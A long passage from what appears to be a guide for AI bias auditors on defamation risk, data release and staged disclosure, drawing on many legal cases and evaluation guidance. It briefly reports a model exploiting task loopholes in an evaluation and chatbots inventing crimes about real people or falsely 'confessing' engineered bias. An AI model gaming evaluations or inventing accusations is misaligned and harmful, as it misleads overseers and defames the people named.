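P has no claim over the first two sentences, because nobody thinks less of a politician because a chatbot praises her. She could have one if the auditor adds a suggestive fact. "M is biased toward P. Her brother-in-law has invested in M's developer" might be true, but many readers would conclude that the family arranged the bias. Many American courts allow claims over false implications of true statements. The plaintiffs in *Bobulinski v. Tarlov* (Oetken, 2024), for instance, claimed both direct defamation and defamation by implication, but they lost.

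The third sentence makes a claim about what happened inside a company, and emails and training records could prove it false. For example, "xAI trained Grok to protect Musk" would have been false in February 2025, because a line in the system prompt caused the behavior.

The fourth accuses P of a secret deal, possibly an illegal one. As a politician, she would have to prove actual malice, but that might not be hard if the auditor wrote "cause unknown" in the paper. She could also put the auditor through a long case before that question was decided. In *Newsom v. Fox News Network* (2026), the Delaware Superior Court let the governor of California continue a defamation suit against Fox. Fox had filed a motion to dismiss and a special motion to strike, which several states provide for ending suits that target speech.

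### Opinions that readers can check

"Biased" is partly a judgment, and American law gives judgments only limited protection. In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), a newspaper column had said that anyone who had been at a certain wrestling match knew the coach later lied about it under oath. The Supreme Court held that being an opinion piece did not in itself protect the column, because a statement such as "In my opinion, Jones is a liar" implies that the writer knows of facts that make Jones a liar. Courts therefore ask whether a statement asserts or implies something that evidence could prove false.

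An opinion is usually safe if the writer correctly states the facts behind it, because readers can then judge it for themselves. An auditor can call a result of 130 against 100 a bias if both numbers appear next to the word.

A federal appeals court in New York applied similar reasoning to science in *ONY v. Cornerstone* (2013). ONY sold a drug for the lungs of premature babies. A study sponsored by the maker of a competing drug found that more babies died after treatment with ONY's drug. ONY complained that the researchers had left out data that would have explained the difference, but did not claim that they had invented any. The court held that scientists are not liable for conclusions on a disputed scientific question if they draw them from genuine data and accurately describe the data and method. The article had also disclosed its weaknesses and the researchers' conflicts of interest.

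*ONY* was mainly a false advertising case, and the protection is weaker when a company repeats the conclusion in a sales brochure. In *Eastman Chemical v. PlastiPure* (2014), another appeals court upheld a verdict against a company for telling customers that a rival's plastic behaved like estrogen. The company had a published paper on the subject, but its brochures made the claim without the paper's details. Companies that sell AI security, such as CrowdStrike and Hirundo, should therefore take more care with marketing copy than with their technical reports.

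The closest precedent for an auditor is the case of Francesca Gino, a Harvard professor who studied dishonesty. Three researchers who write the blog Data Colada suspected that someone had falsified data in four of her papers. They took their evidence to Harvard, which investigated and put her on leave. In June 2023 they published a series of posts. One post argued that somebody had moved rows of data between experimental groups, based on a hidden record inside an Excel file that readers could download and inspect.

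Gino sued Harvard and the three researchers for $25 million. The ACLU, a civil liberties organization, took neither side but asked the court to rigorously apply the rule that protects opinions. In September 2024 Judge Myong Joun dismissed all her defamation claims, as Byrne reported in *Judge Dismisses Francesca Gino's Defamation Claims Against Harvard & Data Colada* (2024). The researchers had shown readers the evidence, so their conclusion was an interpretation that readers could reject. Harvard was helped in the same way by its retraction notices, which did not directly accuse her of fraud and which "disclose at length" the basis for its concerns, according to the passage quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Harvard Professor's Defamation Claim Tossed by Federal Judge* (2024).

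Gino had a better argument about one sentence, in which Data Colada wrote that someone outside Harvard had confirmed that investigators examined the original file and found it modified. The Harvard Crimson reports that she said this implied undisclosed facts that proved her guilt. Her claim over that post failed with the rest, but readers could not check the sentence. An auditor who adds "a source at the developer confirmed this" to an otherwise open report risks facing the same argument.

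Disclosure won the case, but the researchers still had legal bills. Data Colada explained to its readers after a hearing that if Joun did not dismiss the claims, the next step would be discovery, in which each side demands the other's documents. The researchers later asked Joun to make Gino pay their legal bills. He had found her claims weak, but he refused because the researchers hadn't shown that she sued in bad faith, according to Poets&Quants' *Francesca Gino Wins A Round In Her Continuing Courtroom Drama* (2025).

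### Truth, opinion and public interest in England

Under English law, a defendant can win by proving that a statement is substantially true, which Hamlins' *A decade of the Defamation Act 2013* describes as a complete defense. If M praised P 128 times instead of 130, the first sentence would still be substantially true.

The defense of honest opinion fits the second sentence. The writer must indicate the basis of the opinion, at least in general terms, and the opinion must be one that an honest person could have held based on facts that existed at the time. A serious scoring error can therefore make the defense fail. If M in fact praised the two politicians equally often, the auditor's sincere belief that M was biased would not help unless some other fact supported that belief.

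Courts can take years to decide whether a statement is fact or opinion. In 2008 the science writer Simon Singh wrote in the *Guardian* that the British Chiropractic Association "happily promotes bogus treatments". The first judge read this as a factual accusation of dishonesty. In 2010 the Court of Appeal read it as an opinion about the evidence, and the association dropped the case. The dispute became one of the main arguments for the 2013 Act.

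The public interest defense in the *Defamation Act 2013* can protect even a statement that turns out to be false. The statement must be on a matter of public interest, which a chatbot's treatment of politicians surely is, and the defendant must have reasonably believed that publishing it was in the public interest. The court must make appropriate allowance for editorial judgment. An auditor would have to show what checks it made, so a dated record of the second judge and the repeat test would help.

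Another defense covers statements in scientific and academic journals. The journal's editor and at least one expert must have independently reviewed the statement's merit, and the defense fails if the writer acted with malice. The defense also covers fair and accurate summaries of the protected statement. A blog post about a peer-reviewed audit can qualify, but not if it exaggerates the findings, as many university press releases do.

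Blogs and preprints have no such protection of their own. CrowdStrike, for example, published its DeepSeek study as a company blog post. The Act uses the word "journal", so it is unclear whether it covers conference papers, which make up much of AI researchers' peer-reviewed work. Peer review would also take months, which is too long for a warning about an election.

### What a hedge changes

English judges first decide what an ordinary reader would take a statement to mean. For accusations of wrongdoing, they often use three levels of meaning from *Chase v News Group Newspapers* (2002): that someone is guilty, that there are reasonable grounds to suspect them, or that there are grounds to investigate. The defendant has to prove that the meaning the judge chooses is true. The table applies the levels to the third sentence.

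| Chase level | What the auditor might write | What the auditor would have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Guilt | M's developer built in the bias | That the developer did it |
| 2. Reasonable grounds to suspect | M's developer probably built in the bias | Facts that would make a reasonable person suspect the developer |
| 3. Grounds to investigate | Someone should check whether M's developer built in the bias | Facts that justify checking |

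A hedge can reduce what an auditor has to prove, but it can't remove the burden entirely. The judge decides which level a claim falls under. An English judge could easily read the Foundation for Defense of Democracies' title, *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias*, as a level 2 claim, despite the "may".

*Chase* shows how hard level 2 is to prove. *The Sun* had reported a police investigation of a children's nurse over the deaths of patients, and it tried to prove there were reasonable grounds to suspect her. The Court of Appeal rejected the attempt because grounds for suspicion normally have to come from the claimant's own conduct, and the newspaper relied instead on what other people had alleged.

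This makes "P may have arranged it" very hard to defend. The 130 favorable answers came from M, a model that P does not control. They might give someone grounds to investigate the developer, which trained M, but even ten thousand more would not show that P did anything.

Attributing the accusation to someone else doesn't help much either. Under the repetition rule, an English court treats a person who repeats an allegation as if they had made it, so "some users say that P arranged it" must meet the same standard as "P arranged it". American law has a similar rule. Both countries make exceptions, for instance for fair reports of court proceedings. If someone reports a dispute involving the claimant accurately and impartially, the *Defamation Act 2013* also requires the court to disregard their failure to verify the allegation when it judges their public interest defense. An auditor who only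 reports that P's rival has accused P might qualify, but one who also supports the accusation would not be impartial.

### Asking for a reply

The notice period that gives a developer time to find mistakes can also strengthen the auditor's legal position. English judges have considered requests for comment since *Reynolds v Times Newspapers* (1999), whose ten signs of responsible journalism included whether the newspaper had asked the claimant for comment and whether it had printed the gist of the claimant's side. In *Serafin v Malkiewicz* (2020), the Supreme Court said that asking for comment was not a strict requirement of the newer public interest defense, but that failing to ask could contribute to the defense failing or even cause it to fail. An auditor who names P should therefore ask her about the specific claim and print a fair summary of her answer.

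A publisher can also lose a defense after publication. The journalist Carole Cadwalladr said in a 2019 talk that the businessman Arron Banks had lied about his relationship with the Russian government. A judge found that it was reasonable for her to believe that saying this was in the public interest until April 2020, when the Electoral Commission accepted that investigators had found no evidence of offenses. The talk stayed online, and in 2023 the Court of Appeal held her liable for the harm it did after that date, with damages of £35,000. If M's developer produces good evidence that the finding is wrong, the auditor shouldn't leave the original page unchanged, even if publishing it was reasonable at the time.

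American newspapers have no duty to print replies. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that required them to. But how an auditor handles a reply can become evidence of actual malice. A bare denial proves little, since guilty and innocent companies both deny accusations. An auditor who ignored server logs showing that the audit tested the wrong model, however, would look reckless. Adams also notes that courts have treated a refusal to retract a false statement as possible evidence of actual malice.

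### Groups, companies and governments

A member of a large group can't sue over an accusation against the whole group, because it doesn't identify anyone in particular. Members can sue if the group is so small that readers will apply the accusation to each of them. In *Neiman-Marcus v. Lait* (1952), a New York judge let 15 of a department store's 25 salesmen sue over a book that insulted most of them. He dismissed the claims of 30 of the store's 382 saleswomen because that group was too large. American courts often treat about 25 members as the limit, though they have no fixed number.

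The rule matters more for the developer's employees than for religion F. Writing "The company's engineers built in the bias" probably doesn't defame any individual engineer if the company has two thousand of them. But writing "The four-person team that trained M to discuss politics built in the bias" could give all four members a claim, and as private people they might need to prove only negligence.

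Companies can sue too. In England, a company that trades for profit has to show that the statement caused serious financial loss or is likely to. A developer that lost no customers over a blog post would find that difficult. In the United States, a famous developer would probably count as a public figure in a dispute about AI, while a small company that only hosts M might not. An auditor who isn't sure whether the developer or the host caused a problem should be especially careful about blaming the host.

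One American case resembled a dispute between a developer and an auditor. ShotSpotter, which sells a gunshot detection system, sued Vice Media over articles that said it altered evidence at police request. A Delaware judge dismissed the suit in 2022.

Elected public authorities in England and governments in the United States can't sue for libel. Officials can still sue if readers would understand that a statement refers to them personally, so "The ministry favored its own party" is safer than the same sentence naming the minister.

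### Quoting what a model says about real people

An auditor can also commit libel accidentally by quoting a model. Suppose one of M's hostile answers includes the claim that P's rival took bribes, and the auditor prints it to show how unfavorable M's tone was. If the claim is false, the auditor has published it to new readers. The rival, who was only a comparison in the experiment, could have a better libel case against the auditor than P or the developer would.

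Courts are still deciding how far AI companies are liable for such statements. The conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025 and settled in August, after which he advised the company on AI bias. In October he sued Google over 22 statements by its AI tools, most of which accused him of crimes or sexual misconduct. Google argued that he had not shown that anyone else received the statements or that it had acted with actual malice, but it did not argue that any of them were true. On 24 July 2026 Adams refused to dismiss the suit. This was not a finding that Google is liable, because Delaware courts ask at this stage only whether a claim could possibly succeed. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026) describes that standard as unusually permissive.

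Part of Starbuck's evidence came from the chatbot. He says it admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google executives dislike, and to giving 2,843,917 users false statements about him. Google replied that he was asking the court to believe a tool he also accused of constantly making things up. Adams would not rule out that the tool could examine its own design and report on it accurately, and left the question until there is evidence. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) quotes her calling the theory "sensational".

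An auditor should not treat that ruling as permission to publish a model's confession, which may be false, as some in *AuditBench* were. In *St. Amant*, the Supreme Court gave a story based entirely on an unverified anonymous phone call as an example of possible recklessness. An auditor who writes "M admitted that its developer built in the bias" has about as little evidence against the developer.

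Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has a stronger case than Starbuck's in some ways. It says that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above search results, falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing it, and cited pages that contained no such claim. One customer canceled a $150,000 contract. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) notes that the company appears not to be a public figure and to have evidence of real losses. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to a Minnesota state court because Google had waited more than 30 days to move it to federal court. Wolf River had estimated its 2024 losses at $24.7 million, and later put its total damages at $110 million to $210 million.

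OpenAI won *Walters v. OpenAI* in Georgia in 2025. Disclaimers had warned the user that ChatGPT could be wrong, and the one person who received the false statement did not believe it. But in June 2026, a court in Munich held Google directly liable for false AI Overviews, reasoning that a summary is new content and not just a list of links (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*). Google said it would appeal (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling*).

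Even if courts hold developers liable for what their models write, people who repeat it may be liable too. An American auditor who posts a model's answer online might argue that federal law protects people who repost what others have written, but this defense may not work because the auditor wrote the prompt and so helped to produce the answer.

Context offers better protection because courts read a publication as a whole. A report that quotes M's answer about a politician's bribery conviction doesn't accuse the politician if it also states that there was no conviction. But readers will share screenshots of the answer without that correction, so the auditor should remove the name from the quotation or describe the answer instead. An auditor who can't find out whether a claim is true should leave it out.

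The auditor should also act quickly on complaints. James Keene, a former FBI operative, is suing Google in Illinois over AI Overviews that he says described him as a convicted murderer. A judge let part of the case proceed in September 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that Keene filed an amended complaint in October, alleging that the false statements continued long after he told the company about them. An auditor who left a false quotation online after a complaint would find it hard to argue that the mistake was innocent.

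### Suits that avoid defamation law

A company that expects to lose a defamation case can sue on other grounds. In July 2023 X Corp., Musk's social media company, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that had criticized hate speech on the platform. X sued over its terms of service rather than defamation, alleging that CCDH had broken them by collecting posts automatically. It wanted compensation for the advertisers who left after reading the criticism.

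A judge dismissed the case in March 2024, writing that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech", as Kolodny reported in *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk's X against non-profit CCDH thrown out*. The Knight First Amendment Institute and other civil liberties groups had warned that if a company can claim for a damaged reputation under a contract, it can avoid the protections that defamation law gives its critics, as the Institute's *Federal Judge Dismisses Elon Musk's X Corp.'s Lawsuit Against Nonprofit Researchers* explains. X appealed, and at a hearing in 2026 one judge questioned its claim for damages and another doubted that nonprofits could be liable for publishing true information, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*.

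Auditors of AI models are vulnerable to the same tactic, because many developers' terms also forbid automated data collection. The CCDH ruling suggests a developer would struggle to recover the cost of bad publicity this way. The developer could still close the auditor's account or claim for smaller losses, such as the cost of the computing the auditor used.

X sued Media Matters, a left-leaning watchdog, over the method of a study. Media Matters had published screenshots of large companies' advertisements beside pro-Nazi posts. X accepted that the advertisements had appeared there, but said that Media Matters had set up an account to follow extremists and big brands, then refreshed the page until the two came up together. X sued in Texas for disparagement and interference with its contracts, and brought further cases abroad, including one in Ireland. Media Matters argued that X's own terms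 of service required such disputes to go to court in California. A judge there blocked the Irish case, but an appeals court lifted the order in December 2025 because Media Matters had waited too long, according to Varona (2025), in *X Can Still Sue Media Matters In Ireland, 9th Circ. Rules*.

The complaint about refreshing has some force against an audit, whatever its merits against Media Matters. An auditor who publishes M's three worst answers should say how many attempts it took to get them.

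Even an honest statistical error can lead to a lawsuit. Days before the 2024 presidential election, the *Des Moines Register* published a poll that put Kamala Harris three points ahead in Iowa, where Donald Trump won by 13. Dennis Donnelly, an Iowan, sued the newspaper, lost, and appealed. The professional association of American pollsters supported the newspaper in its *Brief of Amicus Curiae American Association for Public Opinion Research* (2026).

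Lawyers call an abusive suit meant to silence criticism a "strategic lawsuit against public participation", or SLAPP. Most American states have laws against them, and the better ones let the defendant seek an early dismissal and recover legal fees. In *Bobulinski v. Tarlov*, Oetken dismissed a suit over a television host's remark and applied New York's rule that a losing plaintiff must pay the defendant's legal fees. But federal judges disagree about whether such state laws apply in their courts, and some of the laws are narrow. The one in Massachusetts, where Gino sued, mainly protects people petitioning the government, which helps explain why the Data Colada researchers had to argue bad faith instead.

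England's law against SLAPPs, passed in 2023, covers only statements about economic crime. An auditor who accused P of taking payment from M's developer might be protected, but one who described M as biased would not. The European Union adopted a broader directive in 2024 and gave its members until 7 May 2026 to put it into national law. It lets courts quickly dismiss clearly unfounded claims and make the claimant pay the defendant's costs. It also bars EU courts from enforcing judgments from abusive lawsuits brought outside the EU. However, the directive covers only civil cases with a cross-border element, and it doesn't provide for early dismissal of claims that are weak but not clearly unfounded.

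### Whom legal caution protects

An auditor who follows all this advice may protect the people who need protection least. Masnick and Cushing of the website Techdirt report that in June 2026 Musk threatened to sue Ro Khanna, a member of Congress, over comments that cited research in *The Lancet* on the effects of government cuts. A congressman can ignore such a threat, but a doctoral student who receives one may delete the study. The law also gives M's developer a claim but gives members of F none, so a lawyer who checks a draft for legal risk will question a careless sentence about the developer and may pass an equally careless one about F.

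The objection about cost is valid. The Data Colada researchers won and still couldn't recover their legal fees, and Media Matters laid off staff in 2024 while fighting a lawsuit from X. An auditor should find out before publishing who would pay for a defense. A university or an insurer may cover it, but a blogger without that support may not be able to afford one.

It is less convincing as an objection to careful wording. Defamation law also protects people with little power, like the nurse in *Chase*, and American law makes it harder for a politician to win a defamation case than for a private person. An auditor who leaves out "the developer built in the bias" and "P arranged it" can still report everything the tests showed.

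The objection is strongest when the auditor has evidence, such as a leaked memo ordering the developer's staff to make M favor P. The public would lose a great deal if the auditor stayed silent, but an English court might still require proof that the memo is real, and that proof would have to come from a source who is afraid to testify. The auditor could take the memo to a newspaper with experienced libel lawyers, which can help confirm it and share the risk.

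When the findings are ordinary test results, legal risk is a poor reason to replace the developer's name with "a leading AI company". M's users would not know that the warning applied to them. Readers would also suspect every leading AI company, because there are so few, and under the small-group rule one that did not develop M might be able to sue.

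## What data to release

An auditor who names M's developer but publishes only a percentage is making an accusation that nobody can check. Releasing the evidence lets readers check it and also protects the auditor. The Data Colada researchers, for example, won their case largely because they had shown readers the evidence they were writing about. But releasing some audit files can hurt people, so the auditor has to decide what to release, to whom and when.

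The group that tested M has six kinds of record, and each lets readers catch a different mistake.

| What the audit produced | What a reader can check with it |
|---|---|
| Prompts | Whether the two versions differ only in the religion, and whether the wording is loaded |
| Raw answers, including refusals | Whether the answers for F really are worse |
| The judge's instructions, scores and reasons | Whether the scoring is fair and another judge agrees |
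| Analysis code | Whether the arithmetic is right, and which answers the group left out |
| Model version, host, date and settings | Whether the result belongs to the deployment that the group names |
| A list of every run, including discarded ones | How many tests the group tried before it found this result |

The raw answers are the hardest data to replace, because nobody can recover what M wrote in March once the developer has changed M. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues tried to repeat 18 studies that used OpenAI's models and had released their materials (*Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, 2025). Only five had packages complete enough to run, and none of the five fully reproduced the published results. Companies often update commercial models without explaining what changed, and even a single version can answer the same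 prompt differently each time. Readers can still recount and rescore saved answers years later.

Many published results omit even the basic settings a reader would need to rerun the test. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 100,000 test results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of cases, the source left out at least one of these settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. For 98.2% of model-test pairs, only one party had reported a result, so readers could not compare it with another party's.

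### Why weak findings need the most openness

Outside testers can contribute most while the evidence for a finding is still weak, which is a reason to release the data before the finding is solid. If a finding has a 46% chance of being true, a second test might raise that to 93% or lower it to 15%. The same test would move a 97% chance only to 99.8% or 87%. Outsiders can't run a comparable test without the prompts and the scoring rules.

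CrowdStrike's study of DeepSeek-R1 left out data that other researchers would need to check it. CrowdStrike published the pattern of its system prompt, its list of added phrases, the number of runs and the judge's accuracy. It did not publish the full set of 50 tasks, the judge's instructions or the 30,250 responses per model, and it described its two Western comparison models only by size and type. It printed the names of the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, which it could hardly have left out because the finding was about them, but it hid the names of 12 of the 13 organizations in its prompts, all except its own. Three of the hidden entries read "another named US-based cybersecurity company", so other researchers can't rerun the tests that used them.

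An additional file with a row for each response, giving the phrase, task, run and score, would have answered many of the doubts about the study. Readers could have used it to pool the twelve Tibet configurations and count how many tasks got worse. It would have contained no code, so it would have been of little use to an attacker.

The researchers who failed to repeat the result put their prompts, DeepSeek-R1's answers and the judge's verdicts in a public repository. Commenters on gersonkroiz's post who suspected the scoring could therefore check it against the code, which nobody could do with CrowdStrike's scoring. When a commenter suggested a separate scoring rule for each task, gersonkroiz replied that the team had already tried this, and uploaded the missing files. The discussion ended with an acknowledgment that the method was fine. This made faulty scoring a much less likely explanation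 for the failure to repeat the result, though it didn't show whether CrowdStrike was right.

Open data can also lead to new false accusations. Someone who searched all 121 of CrowdStrike's configurations would probably find another customer, perhaps the human rights organization on its list, that had a high rate of flawed code just by chance. An auditor can't prevent this, but can state alongside the data how many comparisons are possible and how strong a new result would have to be to be unlikely by chance.

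### Reasons to withhold data

In 2026, Canada's AI safety institute published the AAIMES Network's guidance, *What information should AI evaluators share?* The network is a group of government bodies from ten members, including the United States, Britain and the European Union, that develops methods for testing AI. The guidance lists three kinds of material to withhold: datasets with dangerous contents, techniques for getting around a model's safeguards, and test questions that developers might train on. It does not discuss bias findings, so an auditor has to work out which of these concerns apply to bias findings.

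An auditor should withhold a prompt's exact text only if it reliably causes harm and readers could not easily have guessed it. A prompt that gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent is dangerous because anyone can copy it. Hiding the rest of a prompt about F would protect nobody, because the mention of F triggers the weaker answers and the report has to include that anyway. Some of the paragraphs that Potash found, which can block a whole prompt, might meet this standard for withholding. CrowdStrike's phrases do not, because they made flawed code only somewhat more common, and anyone with the hardware can run DeepSeek-R1 to see what flaws it writes.

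Bias tests are also vulnerable to contamination, which happens when a developer trains a model on the questions auditors use to test it. The Canadian guidance recommends holding back a large proportion of a test set, because developers can also use released questions to generate similar ones for training. The group should hold back some prompts it has already used, so that it can compare M's answers before and after a fix. It could write new paired prompts, which take much less work to write than difficult exam questions, but it would have no record of how M answered them before the fix. It should release the held-back prompts once it has tested the fix or a set date has passed.

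False statements and private information about real people are a much bigger problem in bias tests than in weapons tests, and the Canadian list omits them. M's answers about a politician may include invented crimes, and the auditor could be liable for publishing them. The auditor can delete the false sentence, mark the gap and still publish the score. If the auditor used real résumés or real users' conversations as prompts, the files may also reveal someone's health or religion. Using invented résumés avoids this.

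Nobody can sue over an insult to all the members of F, but the insult could still hurt them. The auditors could publish 20 randomly chosen pairs of answers and give the rest to researchers who ask. A random sample would represent M's behavior more fairly than the ten worst answers, and would give people who dislike F less to quote.

An auditor with an ordinary account has little reason to worry about revealing the developer's secrets, because M would give any customer the same kind of answers. Auditors with inside access, like METR at Anthropic, have more reason to worry because they may see unreleased models or details of their design. Even then, the scores rarely reveal secrets. If the cause of a bias is confidential, such as a hidden instruction to protect a politician, the public interest in knowing it is probably stronger than the developer's interest in hiding it, though an auditor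 under contract should get legal advice before disclosing it.

### What the official guidance covers

The Canadian guidance makes openness the default. Evaluators should at least state the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model and settings, the limits of the result and any conflicts of interest. If they used a model judge, they should give its version and prompt, and say how extensively people checked its scores. The guidance also recommends a confidence interval with almost every result. For the first test of M, evaluators would report that the member of F got the weaker answer in 58% of pairs, with a 95% confidence interval from 51% to 65%.

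The guidance recommends different levels of detail for three audiences. The public should get enough to understand and assess the result. Trusted bodies, such as governments and independent oversight organizations, can see more sensitive material under suitable controls. Developers may need everything, including the weaknesses the test exposed. When evaluators withhold a dataset from the public, they should explain how they built and checked it, and perhaps provide made-up examples.

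Sending the details to a government laboratory works well for a test about biological weapons. But if the finding is that a model favors the governing party, a government institute answers to the people the finding concerns. An auditor with a political finding should send the details to a trusted body that none of the affected parties controls, such as a university laboratory in another country.

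The AAIMES Network's best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026), deals mostly with what evaluators should record. It says they should keep complete logs of the tested model's answers and the judge's work, along with the model version, provider, settings and exact code version. It warns that providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities. DeepSeek-R1 similarly gave different answers on DeepSeek's website and on AWS. The document also tells evaluators to label each run as a debugging, development or final run. Publishing those labels lets readers see whether the "final" run was the only one or the best of several. But the document only asks evaluators to retain these records, so an auditor could follow it without showing them to anyone.

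OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) asks evaluators to report the claim, the tasks, the system they tested and how they checked for misleading results. One of its examples is METR's test of GPT-5.4, which first suggested that the model could complete tasks that take people about 13 hours. Human reviewers found that some of the model's successes came from exploiting loopholes, and excluding those lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. OpenAI wants readers to see which results an evaluator excluded and why. Bias auditors should likewise explain whether and why they excluded refusals, so that readers don't have to guess whether the rates include them, as they do with CrowdStrike's.

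Two features of the playbook favor developers. It recommends private or newly written tasks, which prevent contamination but are harder for outsiders to check. It also makes the details it requests "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns", without specifying who decides what counts as a concern. An auditor could address this by listing everything it withheld, the reason, and who requested each omission.

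Neither the network's document nor OpenAI's playbook covers tests like the one on M. The network excludes "propensity evaluations", which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and OpenAI leaves claims about propensity for later work. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced an American draft that the other guidance builds on, said in January 2026 that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge". Bias auditors can use the existing rules about logs and settings, but for now they have to write their own rules about people.

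### Releasing data in stages

An auditor can replace names with codes while still testing a finding. A team that tested 14 religions could publish the scores for R1 to R14 and leave the key with a university archive to release after a second test. Researchers could share the scores without putting any religion's name in a headline. But anyone with the prompts and access to the model could identify the religions by repeating the test and matching the pattern of scores, and publishing the model's answers would also reveal them. Codes therefore suit a table of scores that needs to stay anonymous for a few weeks.

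Anthropic (2026) releases its security findings in stages on a public dashboard, which had 7,349 entries on 2 November. Until Anthropic has reported a flaw to the software's maintainers, the entry shows only a date and a hash. A hash is a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing even one comma in the file produces a different string, and nobody can work backward from the string to the file. After Anthropic has reported the flaw, the entry also shows its severity. The software's name appears when the disclosure period ends.

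The group that tested M could also publish a hash of its results file before writing to the developer. When it released the file weeks later, anyone could compute the hash again, and a match would show that the group had not changed its results under pressure. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* for flaws they could not yet describe, and promised to publish the files within 135 days of reporting each flaw. They pointed out that a hash does not prove anything about a file's contents, and that the files "could be empty". Similarly, a hash can't show that the test of M was done well.

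A dishonest auditor could publish hashes of ten results files and later reveal only the most striking one. Anthropic promises in *About this dashboard* (2026) never to remove a hash, so readers can at least see how many files remain secret. Anthropic says the dates on its dashboard come from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed the hash. An auditor can remove doubt about the date by emailing the hash to another laboratory on the day it is computed, so that someone else has a record of it.

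If the file contains only a short statement, the auditor should add a long random string before computing the hash. Otherwise someone who guessed the wording of "M gives weaker advice to members of F" could hash it with the name of each religion in place of F until one matched.

A third party can hold test items that developers shouldn't see. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST has started a program that tests models on hidden data, beginning with models that interpret images. An archive or a second laboratory should also hold sensitive answers, apply published rules to requests for them, and report how many requests it refuses. Auditors who control access alone can turn away their critics, and a student who promises "data on request" may have left the university by the time anyone asks.

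Corrections need dates, and the original error should usually stay visible. Anthropic strikes through some mistakes instead of deleting them, and marks withdrawn findings with the date and the reason, if it recorded one. In November, three of its totals were lower than a month earlier, and it explained that many of the findings it had reported were duplicates.

This practice conflicts with the advice to take down false statements about people. When Anthropic withdraws the details of a published finding, its rule is to remove the text but keep the hash and the identifiers. An auditor who has published a false accusation from one of M's answers could likewise replace the sentence with a dated note, so that readers know something was removed without seeing the accusation.

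### A release plan for the finding about Senator Vale

Suppose the auditor has just finished the second test involving Senator Vale. In 456 of 800 pairs, across ten wordings, M wrote the less favorable summary under her name. Before contacting anyone else, the auditor sends the complete results file to a second laboratory and publishes the file's hash.

The auditor then checks the 1,600 summaries for claims that are not in the speech. Twelve summaries under Vale's name falsely say that she was once arrested. The auditor deletes the sentence from the public file, marks each gap, and also deletes the sentence wherever the judge's written reasons quote it. Vale had the less favorable summary in 11 of these 12 pairs. Without them the result is 445 out of 788, or 56% instead of 57%, so the finding doesn't depend on text that the public can't see.

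| Material | Public | Second laboratory | M's developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for all 800 pairs | On publication | Before the notice | With the notice |
| Prompts | Five wordings on publication, the other five 90 days later | All ten wordings | The same five as the public, then the rest |
| Summaries | For the released wordings, without the false sentence | All, uncut | For the released wordings, uncut |
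| Judge's instructions, code, model version and settings | On publication | Before the notice | With the notice |
| List of all runs | On publication | Before the notice | With the notice |

The prompts have to include the name of Vale's colleague, because nobody could repeat the test without it. When the auditor notifies the two politicians, it also sends Vale's office the false sentence about the arrest, because she may want the developer to stop M from repeating it.

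The auditor reports the results for the released and held-back wordings separately. Vale got the less favorable summary in 229 of the 400 released pairs and 227 of the 400 held-back pairs, so readers can see that the auditor did not choose the more striking half to release. If the developer announces a fix within the 90 days, the auditor reruns the held-back prompts and compares the new count with 227.

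Two weeks after publication, a reader of the code finds that it had swapped the two names in 14 pairs, all of which the auditor had counted against Vale's summaries. The auditor adds this note above the original finding:

> **Version 1.1, 17 September.** M wrote the less favorable summary under Senator Vale's name in 442 of 800 pairs. We first reported 456, because our code had swapped the names in 14 pairs. The original code and results are still available below.

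The evidence is weaker, with a z of about 3.0 instead of 4.0, but it still supports the finding. The hash still matches because the mistake was in the code, not the results file. The auditor sends the correction to both politicians, the developer and every journalist who reported the first figure.

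## Publish now or wait: the argument tested on three cases

Some people who read the first figure about Senator Vale will never see the correction. If the auditor had waited another two weeks, it might have caught the mistake before publishing, but M's users would have had no warning during those weeks.

The argument for publishing a preliminary signal at once has three premises:

1. People are using the model now, so it may harm some of them while the auditor runs more tests.
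2. Other researchers can test the claim only if they know about it.
3. A developer that hears about the problem privately can bury it.

The argument for waiting has three of its own:

1. Most weak signals are false.
2. Corrections reach fewer people than accusations do.
3. False alarms discredit later audits.

### Objections to publishing at once

Harm to current users justifies publishing now only if they can act on a warning and the next test would take a long time. For the finding about F, that test would take only a day or two.

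An auditor can also have other researchers test a claim without making it public, by sending its prompts to a second laboratory. Publicity attracts volunteers when a test is cheap and quick, but a claim that is expensive or slow to test can stay in the news for months while hardly anyone checks it, as happened with CrowdStrike's study.

A developer can't suppress a finding if the auditor has set a publication date and kept dated records. Suppression is a more serious concern for auditors who have signed a contract that lets the developer delay publication, or who can't afford a lawsuit.

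### Objections to waiting

Under the assumptions of the earlier Bayes' rule example, 54% of flagged biases were false, and 77% were when the test was small. Those figures apply to statistical differences that an auditor found by searching. When the evidence is instead a record of the model doing the reported behavior, chance can't explain it, but we still don't know how often it happens.

There is good evidence that corrections arrive too late. *Dynamics of Cross-Platform Attention to Retracted Papers* (Peng, Romero and Horvát, 2022) tracked online attention to 3,851 papers that journals later retracted. These papers had attracted more attention than similar papers that were not retracted. By the time of the retraction, people had mostly stopped discussing the results and were talking about the retraction itself.

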